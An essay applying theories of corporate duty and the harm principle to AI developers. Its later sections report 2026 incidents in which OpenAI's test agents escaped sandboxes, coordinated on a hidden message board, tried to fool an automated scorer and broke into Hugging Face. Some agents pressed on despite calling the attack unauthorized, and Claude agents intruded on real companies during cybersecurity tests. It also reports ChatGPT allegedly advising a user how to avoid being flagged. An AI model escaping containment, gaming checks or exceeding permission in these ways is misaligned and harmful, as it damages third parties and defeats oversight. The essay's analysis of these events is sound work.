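If duties depend on being able to respond to reasons, badly run companies might seem to escape them. Williams describes a firm that repeatedly behaves badly and has second-rate executives, short-term shareholders and feeble regulators. The theory seems to imply that this firm is less responsible than a well-run one. Williams thinks we should treat this as a practical problem of how to deal with such firms, and that good regulation helps make them capable of acting responsibly. For instance, the law could require the water company to name someone who must answer emergency requests, so that it could not excuse itself by saying the letter was in the wrong in-tray.

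Punishing a company is more troubling, because companies can pass their penalties on to others, as Williams notes. Suppose a court fines the water company £400,000, a fifth of its annual profit, for refusing to help. The shareholders may absorb the loss, or the managers may dismiss 16 workers who each earn £25,000 a year. None of the 16 had a vote on the filter, and some may drink from the well.

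Punishing a company can hurt people who did nothing wrong, just as a parent's prison sentence can hurt their children. But the parent suffers too, whereas a company's financial loss falls entirely on people who often did not make the decision. This is a reason for the law to prefer direct orders to fines. Officials can collect the filter, and if the directors lock the gates, the court can penalise the directors.

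### The people inside a company

One could accept that companies have duties and still say that their liberty matters only as the liberty of the people in them. Mill's defence of the freedom to unite fits this view well. In *Corporate Power*, Rector (2021), a critic of the modern corporation, describes a liberal view in which business corporations, like other associations, express the freedom of the people who form them.

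On this view, when the state wants to coerce a company that has done no harm, we should ask which people the coercion would restrict and what it would stop them from doing. Suppose the water company has 10,000 shareholders with equal stakes. If lending the filter cost the company £200,000 and the town paid nothing, each shareholder would lose £20. A worker whom the company sent home for the month without pay might lose £2,000. The owners would hardly notice an order that left some employees unable to pay the rent, so the town should make sure its compensation reaches the employees.

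Coercion can disrupt people's way of life as well as cost them money. Suppose the filter belonged instead to an order of monks who bottle spring water by hand as part of their religious life. Closing their workshop might cost only £5,000, but it would interfere more deeply with how they have chosen to live. The derivative view can explain why the state should be more reluctant to interfere with the monastery than with the bottling plant.

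A company's freedom often belongs to very few of the people in it. If Ciepley is right that governments give corporations authority over their members, the company's liberty to refuse to lend the town its filter is the board's liberty, and it includes the power to give orders to everyone else. The workers might gladly lend the filter, so we cannot assume that they all agreed to the board's refusal.

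The view faces a more serious difficulty if its holders also say that only individuals can have duties. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, reported on a seminar where a participant objected that firms "are not passers-by" and that the owners have obligations "but not the firm." But none of the 10,000 shareholders can hand over the filter. If each of them owes only what she can do herself, perhaps writing a letter to the board, then nobody owes the town the filter.

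Combining the two views, as List and Pettit do, is better. The company can owe the duty because it can carry it out, and the burden of enforcing the duty matters because of its effects on people. Coercing a large company that has harmed no one is then usually easier to justify than coercing a harmless person, though how much easier depends on whose wages, savings and way of life are at stake.

### From influence to responsibility

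Large companies can often press suppliers, and sometimes governments, to treat people better. Whether this power gives them duties became a practical question at the United Nations after 2000, when its Global Compact asked companies to support human rights within their "sphere of influence". The Compact modelled this sphere as a set of concentric circles, with employees at the centre, followed by suppliers, the marketplace, the community and governments. A later UN draft was an attempt to define companies' legal obligations using the same idea.

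John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights, thought it was a mistake to hold companies responsible wherever they have influence. In *Clarifying the Concepts of "Sphere of influence" and "Complicity"* (2008), he argued that "influence" had two meanings. A company has an "impact" when its own activities or relationships are causing harm. It has "leverage" when it can affect what other people do, including people who are causing harm or could prevent it. Ruggie thought companies were responsible for their impact. Making them responsible wherever they have leverage, he wrote, would require assuming that "can implies ought", and they would then have to answer for harms they had not contributed to.

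He also thought that such a rule would invite manipulation. A government might deliberately neglect its duties in the hope that public pressure would make a rich company take them over. The county in our example has less reason to buy a filter if it knows that it can always send for the company's.

Ruggie's final rules, the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* published by the UN's human rights office (OHCHR), require somewhat more than his early reports did. Companies must avoid "causing or contributing to" harm. They must also try to prevent or mitigate harm to which they contributed nothing, if a business relationship directly links that harm to what they do, make or sell.

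Suppose a clothing company discovers that a factory making its shirts has locked the fire exits. The company did not ask for this, and its prices and deadlines did not encourage it. Under the Principles, it should still act. According to *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility* (Wood 2012), it should use whatever leverage it has and look for ways to get more. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account that leaving might make the workers worse off.

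Wood takes this to be a modest duty based on leverage, since a company that contributes nothing to a harm can be responsible only because it can influence those who do. That is partly right, but the Principles require a link as well as leverage. A company that had just as much influence over the factory but bought nothing from it would have no such duty under them.

Wood builds his own theory on this combination. He argues that a company must use its leverage when four conditions hold.

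1. It has a morally significant connection to the victim or the wrongdoer.
2. It can make an appreciable difference, alone or with others.
3. It can do so at an acceptable cost.
4. The threat to human rights is substantial.

The connection may come from a relationship, such as employing the victim, or from the relevance of the company's business to the interest at stake. Wood thinks that a glue manufacturer has more reason than other firms to do something about children who sniff glue. A Norwegian oil company in Nigeria need not protest when a court in another part of the country sentences a woman to death by stoning, if the company has no business there and no tie to the case. A company must accept a greater burden when its connection is stronger.

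He agrees with Ruggie that power alone does not create a duty to help. Otherwise, a prosperous Canadian firm with no ties to Cambodia would have to help Cambodian children simply because it could. He also reports the philosopher Tom Sorell's argument that if duties rose and fell with wealth, a small firm with a thin profit margin could neglect its workers' safety without blame.

The town has quite a strong claim to the water company's help under Wood's test. If the company is local, it has a tie to the people in danger, and the danger concerns drinking water, which it sells. But it would be strange if these connections mattered much when hundreds of people might die. The town would need the filter just as badly if an unrelated business owned it. Wood allows for such cases with a separate duty of rescue, which applies even to strangers but requires only a modest sacrifice. Ruggie seems to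 leave room for such a duty too. In a 2010 report that Wood quotes, he granted that in natural disasters and public health emergencies "any social actor with capacity" may have compelling reasons to contribute temporarily.

So the two men disagree less about emergencies than about ordinary business, where the danger is less immediate and the firm's connection to it matters more. Wood holds that firms in ordinary business have a duty to make a reasonable effort, and that this duty varies in strength. He accepts that the line between having the duty and not having it must be vague. That vagueness is tolerable in a moral theory but would be a poor basis for a fine, because a company could not tell beforehand how much effort was enough. The Guiding Principles avoid this problem because they do not themselves create legal duties. A legislature that wanted to enforce such a duty would do better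 to require definite steps, such as inspecting suppliers' fire exits and reporting the findings.

### When only one firm can help

In *Do Firms with Unique Competencies for Rescuing Victims of Human Catastrophes Have Special Obligations?* (2006), the business ethicist Thomas Dunfee defends a stronger duty for a smaller group of firms. He argues that a firm with a unique ability to rescue the victims of a catastrophe must devote substantial resources to helping them. His example is AIDS in sub-Saharan Africa, where drug companies had an ability that other firms lacked.

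Money for drugs helps only if someone will make and sell enough of them, and where a patent prevents others from making a drug, that depends on one company. This is a reply to the possible objection that any rich firm could have paid for the drugs. In a seminar reported by Knowledge at Wharton, a participant raised a similar point, asking why an individual should not buy them.

The patent also weakens the company's claim that the state should leave it alone, because a patent works only if the state threatens anyone else who makes the drug. If the state withdraws that threat during an epidemic, it takes something valuable from the company and may owe compensation, but it does not force the company to make anything. The grant view is more persuasive here than it was for limited liability in general, because the patent itself stops others from supplying the drug.

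Dunfee also says that a firm must spend at least the largest of four sums: what it spent on social projects last year, its five-year trend, the average for its industry and the national average. A firm in financial trouble may spend less. If the figures for the water company are £5,000, £8,000, £20,000 and £15,000, it must spend at least £20,000 on the rescue, only a tenth of what it would lose by lending the filter.

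A definite sum appeals to managers because they would otherwise face an open-ended demand. One speaker at the Wharton seminar said that rescue has a "built-in limit", but that is truer of saving a drowning swimmer than of responding to an epidemic that lasts for decades. The formula also has little to do with what the victims need, and it has an odd effect on generous firms. A company that gave away £100,000 last year would owe at least £100,000 in the next catastrophe, while a rival that had never given anything would owe only the average. If the law enforced the formula, firms would have a reason to give less in quiet years. A duty to supply the drug or the filter at a fair price seems better, because it is based on what only that firm can do.

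### Strangers who could act together

Several people or firms acting together could easily prevent some harms that none of them could prevent alone. Wood discusses a case in which customers in a bar passively watched a rape. He supposes that no single customer could have stopped it. The customers had no chairman and no way of voting, so they were not an organisation that could have had a duty to step in. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that none of them had done anything wrong.

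Wood answers that each customer had a duty to try to get the others to act. Stephanie Collins has developed a general theory along these lines. She argues that a group without a decision procedure cannot have duties, but that its members may each have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. She calls these collectivisation duties.

Suppose there are six customers and three could overpower the attacker. Each may think it useless and dangerous to step forward alone. But anyone can say, "I'll go if two of you come with me." Whoever says this takes little risk unless two others agree, and by then the three are strong enough. So being unable to stop the attacker alone does not excuse a customer who never spoke. It may excuse someone who called out and got no answer, provided she also phoned the police.

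The whole of this duty would be hard to turn into law. A court would have to decide whether the others would have responded if one customer had spoken up, and a frightened person has only seconds to judge that. The law can more reasonably punish people for not phoning the police, which each of them could have done alone. It can also put someone in charge before an emergency, as it does by giving a ship's captain authority over the passengers.

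Members of an industry have more time to organise than customers in a bar, and it is easier to see what they could have arranged. Suppose five bottling companies have no trade association. None can afford to keep its own spare filter for emergencies, but all five could easily afford to share one. Each has a duty to suggest this, or at least to listen when another firm does. If they do nothing, the state can set up a joint body and charge each firm a fifth of the cost. The state can do the same wherever no firm can afford to take a precaution alone, whether the firms make chemicals or train AI models.

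The harm-causation view would forbid the state from forcing firms to form a joint body unless their own business was dangerous. The harm-prevention view permits it if the joint body would prevent enough harm to justify the burden, which might be quite small for each firm. But firms that meet to share a filter could also use those meetings to fix the price of bottled water, so the law should specify what they may discuss.

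## Whether AI developers cause, risk, enable or merely fail to prevent harm

The question of whether training AI models is dangerous became much less abstract in the summer of 2026. *Frontier developers*, such as OpenAI (which makes the chatbot ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes its rival, Claude), are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In July, both companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI also faced lawsuits over a mass shooting in Canada because it had closed the killer's account months earlier without telling the police.

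The same AI developer can cause one harm, risk another, make it easier for users to cause a third, and fail to prevent a fourth. So asking whether AI companies in general are harmless is not very useful, and we have to consider each harm separately.

### The break-ins

Both companies were testing how well their models could attack computer systems, to learn which safeguards the models needed. They were testing *agents*, AI models that can act on a computer, for example by running programs and opening websites, without a person approving each step. In such a test, the agent has to break into a dummy system and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag.

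OpenAI ran its test on isolated virtual computers and switched off some of the safeguards from its released products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past the isolation, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

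The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks, although the scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

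METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. The investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so the numbers are approximate. Nobody disputes that the intrusion happened. In its technical report, OpenAI admits that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The intrusion was a harm on either of the usual definitions, since it set back Hugging Face's interests and violated its property rights.

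Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. In the most serious incident, Claude got into a company database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran before the package site removed it about an hour later.

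### Whether the agents' choices protect the developer

In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive says he strongly believes that OpenAI had no malicious intent. But a person can cause harm without malice, and the harm-causation view also lets the law coerce people who cause harm through carelessness. It is harder to determine whether OpenAI caused the intrusion or only its agents did.

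Bea is not the proximate cause of the deaths in the town, because Alan's voluntary decision to poison the well came between her sale and the deaths. There is a short argument that OpenAI does not have this protection.

1. OpenAI's test led to the intrusion, and only the behaviour of its AI agents came between them.
2. Behaviour counts as a voluntary act of the relevant kind only if it comes from a responsible agent, one that we can properly hold to account.
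3. An AI system is not a responsible agent.
4. So no voluntary act intervened, and OpenAI was a proximate cause of the intrusion.

If this is right, OpenAI is in much the same position as a man whose dog digs under the fence and bites a neighbour. Nobody thinks the man is a mere bystander just because the dog did the biting.

The transcripts give some support to the opposing view, which denies the third premise. A dog does not consider whether the neighbour's garden is out of bounds, but one of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Another paused because it "should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", until a third posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. A system that can state the reason against an action, and sometimes stop because of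 it, seems to meet at least part of the test that List and Pettit set for companies. If a company can be an agent with duties without having a body or feelings, it is not obvious why an AI system could not be one.

However, being responsible takes more than being able to state reasons. We let Alan's choice protect Bea partly because Alan is there to answer for it. The town can put him on trial and make him pay what he can. Nobody can do anything like this to an agent that owns nothing and stops existing when the test ends. If its choices protected OpenAI, Hugging Face would have no complaint against anyone. This is a good reason not to extend a rule about human choices to the agents, though it does not prove that they were not responsible, since there may be wrongs for which nobody can be made to answer.

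A developer also has far more influence over its model than Bea has over her customers. The speaker outside the corn dealer's house only worked up a mob, whereas training shapes what the model tends to do in the first place. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. The training then rewarded the cheating, and OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to what happened in July.

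Anthropic's case is simpler because we do not have to decide what kind of agent Claude is. Suppose a film director hands an actor a loaded gun, tells him it is a prop and asks him to fire it at a colleague. The actor is a fully responsible adult and pulls the trigger voluntarily, but he is following the director's instructions and acting on a false belief that the director gave him. The director is therefore still responsible. Similarly, Anthropic told Claude to attack and told it that nothing it could reach was real. The comparison is weaker for the four runs in which an older model, Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on, because an actor who realised the gun was loaded and fired anyway would share the blame.

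If the agents were responsible for what they did, as the opposing view holds, OpenAI would resemble a firm that trains thousands of burglars, rewards them for getting past locks and houses them behind a door they have opened before. The firm would not be the proximate cause of the burglaries, but it would have exposed the neighbours to risk, which the harm-causation view covers. So whether AI systems are responsible for their actions affects how much we should blame developers, but makes little difference to whether the law may coerce them.

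### What OpenAI could have foreseen

OpenAI has a better defence if nobody could have expected its agents to behave as they did. We do not usually say that a woman caused a fire by leaving a glass of water on a windowsill, even if the glass focused sunlight onto the curtains.

This defence gets weaker over the summer. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to the same kind of test that later led to the break-in, but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the internal service they had been using to communicate. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and by 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face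 breach* (2026) concluded that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several signs. OpenAI replies that the leaders who handled the July alarm did not know about the message board or understand its significance, but accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

An organisation can fail to understand what some of its own staff have seen, but that failure is usually a reason for it to organise itself better and does not make a repeated event unexpected.

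Anthropic had less warning. The earliest of its incidents dates from April, and nobody noticed any of them until the review in late July. But checking whether a machine is connected to the internet is an ordinary precaution, and Anthropic says that careful checks beforehand could have revealed the problem sooner. Irregular could have checked too. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a sensible way to approach repairs, but it was not claiming to be the only cause.

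*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines causation more exactly. Roughly, doing one thing rather than another causes an outcome if three conditions hold. First, the act and the outcome both occurred. Second, the outcome would have been different if the person had done the other thing, perhaps with some other facts held as they actually were. Third, the description of the cause includes nothing superfluous. An absence can be a cause, so leaving the connection unchecked counts, as does resuming the test on 7 July rather than keeping it closed. Several parties' acts can meet these conditions at once, and an act that meets them is still a cause even if someone or something else made a later choice that contributed to the outcome.

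Beckers and colleagues say that an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse for that person than a *default*, a level of well-being that depends on the context. The default for Hugging Face is easy to choose, because a company can expect strangers to leave its servers alone. They also mention that the law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland recommended making the manufacturer, not the driver, legally responsible when a self-driving car crashes. The commissions evidently did not think the manufacturer should escape responsibility because the car made the decisions.

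### How dangerous the activity is

Other developers may say that somebody else was responsible for the break-ins. Under the harm-causation view, the law can still coerce them if their own work exposes people to a definite risk, but the evidence that it does is uneven.

OpenAI says that its models, without enough safeguards, can find and exploit weaknesses across multiple computer systems. It expects many other companies' models to reach the same level soon, including models anyone can download. METR's findings support OpenAI's account, which also described an embarrassing failure of its own. These are reasons to take the account seriously, even though a company might make such claims to alarm people about its rivals or impress them with its own technology.

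It is harder to say how often such a failure would occur. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs ended in a break-in, about one in 23,500. At OpenAI, roughly 700 of the 1,200 agents that used the message board joined the attack, or nearly six in ten. Anthropic's rate is low mostly because agents on its test machines rarely came across a route to a real target, whereas OpenAI's rate shows how many agents took part once others had found a route and were recruiting. A regulator who looked only at Anthropic's rate would badly underestimate the danger of letting agents communicate without supervision.

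Neither figure is much of a guide to ordinary use, because the companies had told the agents to attack things and had removed safeguards. Both companies say the protections on their released products would have caught the behaviour, although nobody outside the companies has confirmed this. Anthropic also noticed that its newest model was the only one of the three to stop once it had identified its target as real. It warned against reading much into that, since the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

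Still, these break-ins happened during testing, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. A developer can therefore endanger people before it releases anything. In that respect it is more like the laboratory with the new virus than like Bea, whose poison is harmless until a customer buys it.

The evidence for much worse harms, such as an AI system causing mass deaths, is only partial. The July events show that agents can escape from isolation, coordinate in large numbers and continue even when they recognise that they lack permission, which are some of the steps that might lead to such a disaster. They do not show that agents would kill anyone. Nobody was hurt, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and Anthropic saw no sign in its runs of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Computer intrusion by poorly contained agents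 is therefore a definite risk in Mill's sense, but nobody can yet measure the risk of catastrophe.

### What users choose to do

A chatbot can also contribute to harm because a user asks it for help. The user then makes the same kind of choice that protects Bea, so the developer enables the harm rather than proximately causing it.

The amount of help a chatbot gives matters, because restricting it saves nobody if a murderer could do just as well without it. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested how much AI models help with laboratory work in biology. They had 153 novices attempt the work, some with the models and some without. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those without.

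These results are only partly reassuring. If the groups were about the same size, the percentages amount to roughly four people against five, so one more success among the AI users would have closed the gap. A trial with so few successes could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction. The models dated from mid-2025, about a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The trial also tested beginners doing laboratory work, so it doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist or someone who wanted to commit a crime that needs only a computer.

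Developers try to limit misuse with *guardrails*, restrictions on what a product will do. Kevin Mills, a philosopher at MIT, argues in *Technology, liberty, and guardrails* (2024) that companies may use guardrails only to prevent people from misusing a technology by accident or, when proportionate, to stop people from using it to violate other people's rights. He thinks that an unlimited authority to impose guardrails is incompatible with proper respect for users' freedom. If guardrails are limited in this way, people will inevitably misuse some technologies, but he thinks we have excellent reasons to accept this for the sake of liberty.

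His test gives sensible results in simple cases. A chatbot may warn someone who is about to mix two cleaning products that would produce a poisonous gas, and it may refuse to help Alan with the well. It should not refuse to write a vulgar poem or defend an unpopular opinion. Refusing to discuss poisons at all would be disproportionate, like requiring a doctor's certificate, which Mill rejected, because nearly everyone who asks is more like the farmer with rats than like Alan.

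A company arguably doesn't coerce anyone by declining to help when there are plenty of alternatives. A bookseller who refuses to stock a novel, for example, leaves his customers free to buy it elsewhere. But only a handful of firms make the most capable models, and if they all adopt the same restriction, users may have no alternative. John Stuart Mill feared social pressure for a similar reason. Even so, Kevin Mills's argument is more persuasive when applied to guardrails that the state requires, because the state would then be coercing both the developer and its users.

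The test is harder to apply to users who may hurt themselves. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) counted more than 40 earlier lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harms to or by chatbot users. An adult who deliberately harms only herself violates nobody's rights, so neither of Mills's reasons clearly covers her. But Mill's principle does not forbid interfering with children, or with people who still need others to look after them, for their own good. A guardrail could therefore be justified for one user and paternalistic for another who types the same words, and the developer often does not know which one it is serving.

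On Mills's view, a developer that adopts proportionate guardrails may still enable some crimes but does nothing wrong by releasing its product. That seems right, provided the developer did not know what a particular user was planning.

### The account that OpenAI closed

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, from the small town of Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. The reason, according to a lawsuit quoted by NPR, was "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account and did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and a member of staff at the local secondary school, and finally herself.

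The shooter had meanwhile opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police named her, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). The company said that it reported users only when there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that her first account had not seemed to meet that standard. OpenAI also worried that users might find it distressing if the police turned up at their door, according to the radio site Seek Your Sounds.

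In an April letter quoted in The Standard's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". OpenAI has also said it would have reported the account under the guidelines it adopted later.

Seven families sued OpenAI in April, thirty more people who had been at the school sued on 2 September, and British Columbia sued on 21 September. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call" to the police "could have prevented the tragedy". The plaintiffs allege that the staff who reviewed the account thought it a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the company's public relations side overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, denies that political or public relations considerations played a part.

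In November, OpenAI asked a federal court in California to dismiss the lawsuits, which by then numbered 41. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026), the company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protects conversations with chatbots. It also argued that it had no duty to warn anyone, because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that none of the user's more than 10,000 messages had mentioned the school.

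Meanwhile OpenAI was trying to keep the conversations secret. It challenged an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). It also asked the California court to seal the records. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused most of that request on 3 December. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) says she allowed redactions only for instructions on making weapons and for one name, and ordered the parties to file the rest publicly on 8 December.

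### Silence and advice

If OpenAI's only part in the shooting was to keep quiet, its position is like Carla's. The argument for enforcing easy rescue applies to anyone who knows of a grave danger and can easily help, so OpenAI could have had a duty, at least a moral one, without being a psychotherapist.

The main fact in dispute is whether OpenAI knew of a credible threat. If its reviewers concluded that the threat was credible, the company had much stronger evidence than a rumour. It would matter little that the messages never named the school, because someone who overhears a plan to shoot people in a crowded place ought to call the police even if he doesn't know which place.

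The burden of reporting is more complicated than it was for Carla. A phone call is little trouble for a company, but the police may visit a user over a short story or a bad joke. The families' lawyers allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands." Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's software flags 10,000 accounts a year for talk of violence, that its reviewers consider 200 of those users credible threats, and that two of the 200 would carry out a massacre. Reporting every flag would send the police to 9,998 people who would not, while reporting only the credible threats would send them to 198. Many people would accept the smaller number to stop two massacres. The worry about thousands of reports is therefore a good objection to reporting every flag, but a poor one to reporting an account that the company's own reviewers had singled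 out.

Nobody can know whether calling the police would have saved anyone, since the shooting came eight months later and the police might have found no grounds to act. But a duty to warn does not depend on whether the warning would have worked, just as a bystander's duty to phone for an ambulance does not depend on whether it arrives in time.

It is still doubtful that the silence caused the deaths. Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm helps explain why people disagree. If the default is that a company that learns of a credible threat tells the police, OpenAI's silence may have left the victims worse off than the default, but if the default is that the company never learned anything, the silence made no difference. Beckers and colleagues see it as a virtue that their definition turns disputes about harm into disputes about the right default. But the choice between these two defaults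 depends, as it did for Carla, on whether OpenAI had a duty to speak.

OpenAI may have done more than keep quiet. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* repeats a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar, on her second account, how to avoid being flagged again. Judge Corley called the chatbot's responses a central issue, including those to a user who said she was a minor struggling with her mental health. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) quotes the families' lawyer, Jay Edelson, as saying that "the chatbot is helping plan murders", which he contrasts with a search for where to buy a gun.

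If the allegation is true, OpenAI's product did something like what Bea does when she tells Alan which brand of poison nobody will taste. But Bea knows what she is saying, whereas apparently no one at OpenAI knew that the second account existed, so the company looks more like a careless supplier than an accomplice. The shooting was still Van Rootselaar's own choice, so OpenAI would not be its proximate cause. But OpenAI would have enabled the shooting, and could not claim that it merely failed to prevent it.

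### Which developers have harmed nobody

OpenAI and Anthropic have now harmed others, because their agents broke into other people's computers and no responsible person's choice came between the tests and the damage. Even Tunick's strict reading of the harm principle, if his requirement of malice is dropped, permits coercing both companies to prevent more such break-ins.

Causing one kind of harm does not by itself open a developer to coercion over every harm that AI might do. A baker who has given his customers food poisoning has no special reason to accept a speed limit. Anthropic's failure to check an internet connection was unrelated to the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, and OpenAI's responsibility for the shooting depends on facts that were still in dispute in December. These events also do not show that any developer has caused deaths on a large scale. Someone who holds the harm-causation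 view can therefore accept rules about containing agents and still ask for separate evidence before accepting rules about biological weapons. The evidence will sometimes overlap, though, since a company that cannot contain its agents in a hacking test may not be able to contain them in a biology test either.

The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. An agent that cheats on a task inside a sealed test harms no outsider, so some companies with no known break-ins may truthfully say that they have hurt nobody. But if they train agents of similar ability, they are taking part in an activity that has already gone wrong at two of their rivals. They are like the expert on the deserted road, who must obey the speed limit despite never having hit anyone.

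A small firm whose model can only translate menus neither causes nor risks an intrusion. The law could make it help prevent one only because it had something useful, such as spare computers for analysing the attack. A frontier developer can be in the same position when the danger comes from somebody else's system. Suppose that, while OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face, a rival company had a model that could have traced them in an hour. Whatever risks the rival was running in its own laboratory, it had no part in that attack, so an order to lend its model to Hugging Face would rest only on its ability to help, like the order to lend the filter.

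## Which legal duties on AI developers each view permits

Ordering a developer to lend its model to the victim of someone else's attack would be unusual. Most duties governments have imposed on AI developers are milder, and they apply because of what the developer itself is building.

At the start of December 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law, and states were writing their own (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). California's Senate Bill 53 is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 takes effect the same day, but its audits and transparency reports do not begin until 2028 (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). Congress may eventually override some of these laws, but Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the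 leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that stricter state laws would survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

The Illinois law largely follows California's and New York's. Its main requirements are that developers publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and register with the state (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Unlike the other two, it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test their models, assess and reduce that risk, and report serious incidents.

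The table lists these duties alongside four others that a government might impose. A view "allows" a duty if it permits coercing the company in this way. The duty may still be unwise or unfair.

| Duty | What it rests on | Harm-causation view | Harm-prevention view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety plan (California, New York, Illinois) | Risking | Allows it | Allows it if publishing changes what developers do |
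| Reporting safety incidents (the three states, EU) | Risking, or causing if someone was harmed | Allows it | Allows it |
| Independent audits (Illinois) | Risking | Allows it | Allows it if auditors find real faults |
| Reducing systemic risk (EU) | Risking and enabling | Allows it | Allows it |
| Reporting dangerous users to the police | Capacity alone, or enabling if the chatbot helped | Allows it only if the chatbot helped or silence counts as a cause | Allows it |
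| Customer checks by cloud companies | Enabling | Allows it if renting to unknown customers counts as risky | Allows it |
| Supplying defensive tools | Capacity alone, unless the developer's own model adds to the danger | Forbids it, with the same exception | Allows it |
| A ban on training certain systems | Risking | Allows it if training them poses a definite risk | Allows it if the ban would prevent harm |

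### Plans, reports and audits

The harm-prevention view is sometimes less permissive than the harm-causation view. If training frontier models is dangerous, the harm-causation view by itself permits requiring developers to publish a plan that nobody reads. The harm-prevention view rules out this requirement because it prevents no harm.

Safety plans can prevent harm if developers have to keep to them. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must "implement" and "comply with" their plans as well as publish them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But each developer writes its own plan, so the law gives it a reason to promise little. Suppose one company promises to check every week that its test computers are offline and misses a week, while another promises only to "take connectivity seriously". Only the first company has broken the law, even though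 its plan is better.

Audits don't entirely solve this problem. Illinois requires auditors to be independent and to have access to the necessary material, according to DLA Piper (2026), but their job is to check whether the developer has followed the framework rules. An auditor could truthfully certify that a company had kept its promises even if those promises were very modest. The European duty to reduce risk avoids this but is vaguer, since a developer may not know in advance how much reduction is enough.

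The case that a legal duty would prevent harm is strongest for incident reporting, because one company's failure can alert others. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found break-ins it had missed. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) reports that Meta made a similar disclosure in August. Yet it also cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face incident. If they are right, the laws are too narrow. Both views would allow a legislature to make OpenAI report a break-in by its own agents.

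### What the thresholds measure

All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred million billion billion calculations, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Calculations are not dangerous in themselves, but legislators count them because developers can estimate the number before training begins, and because models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable. The threshold is therefore a proxy for risk before anyone can test the model.

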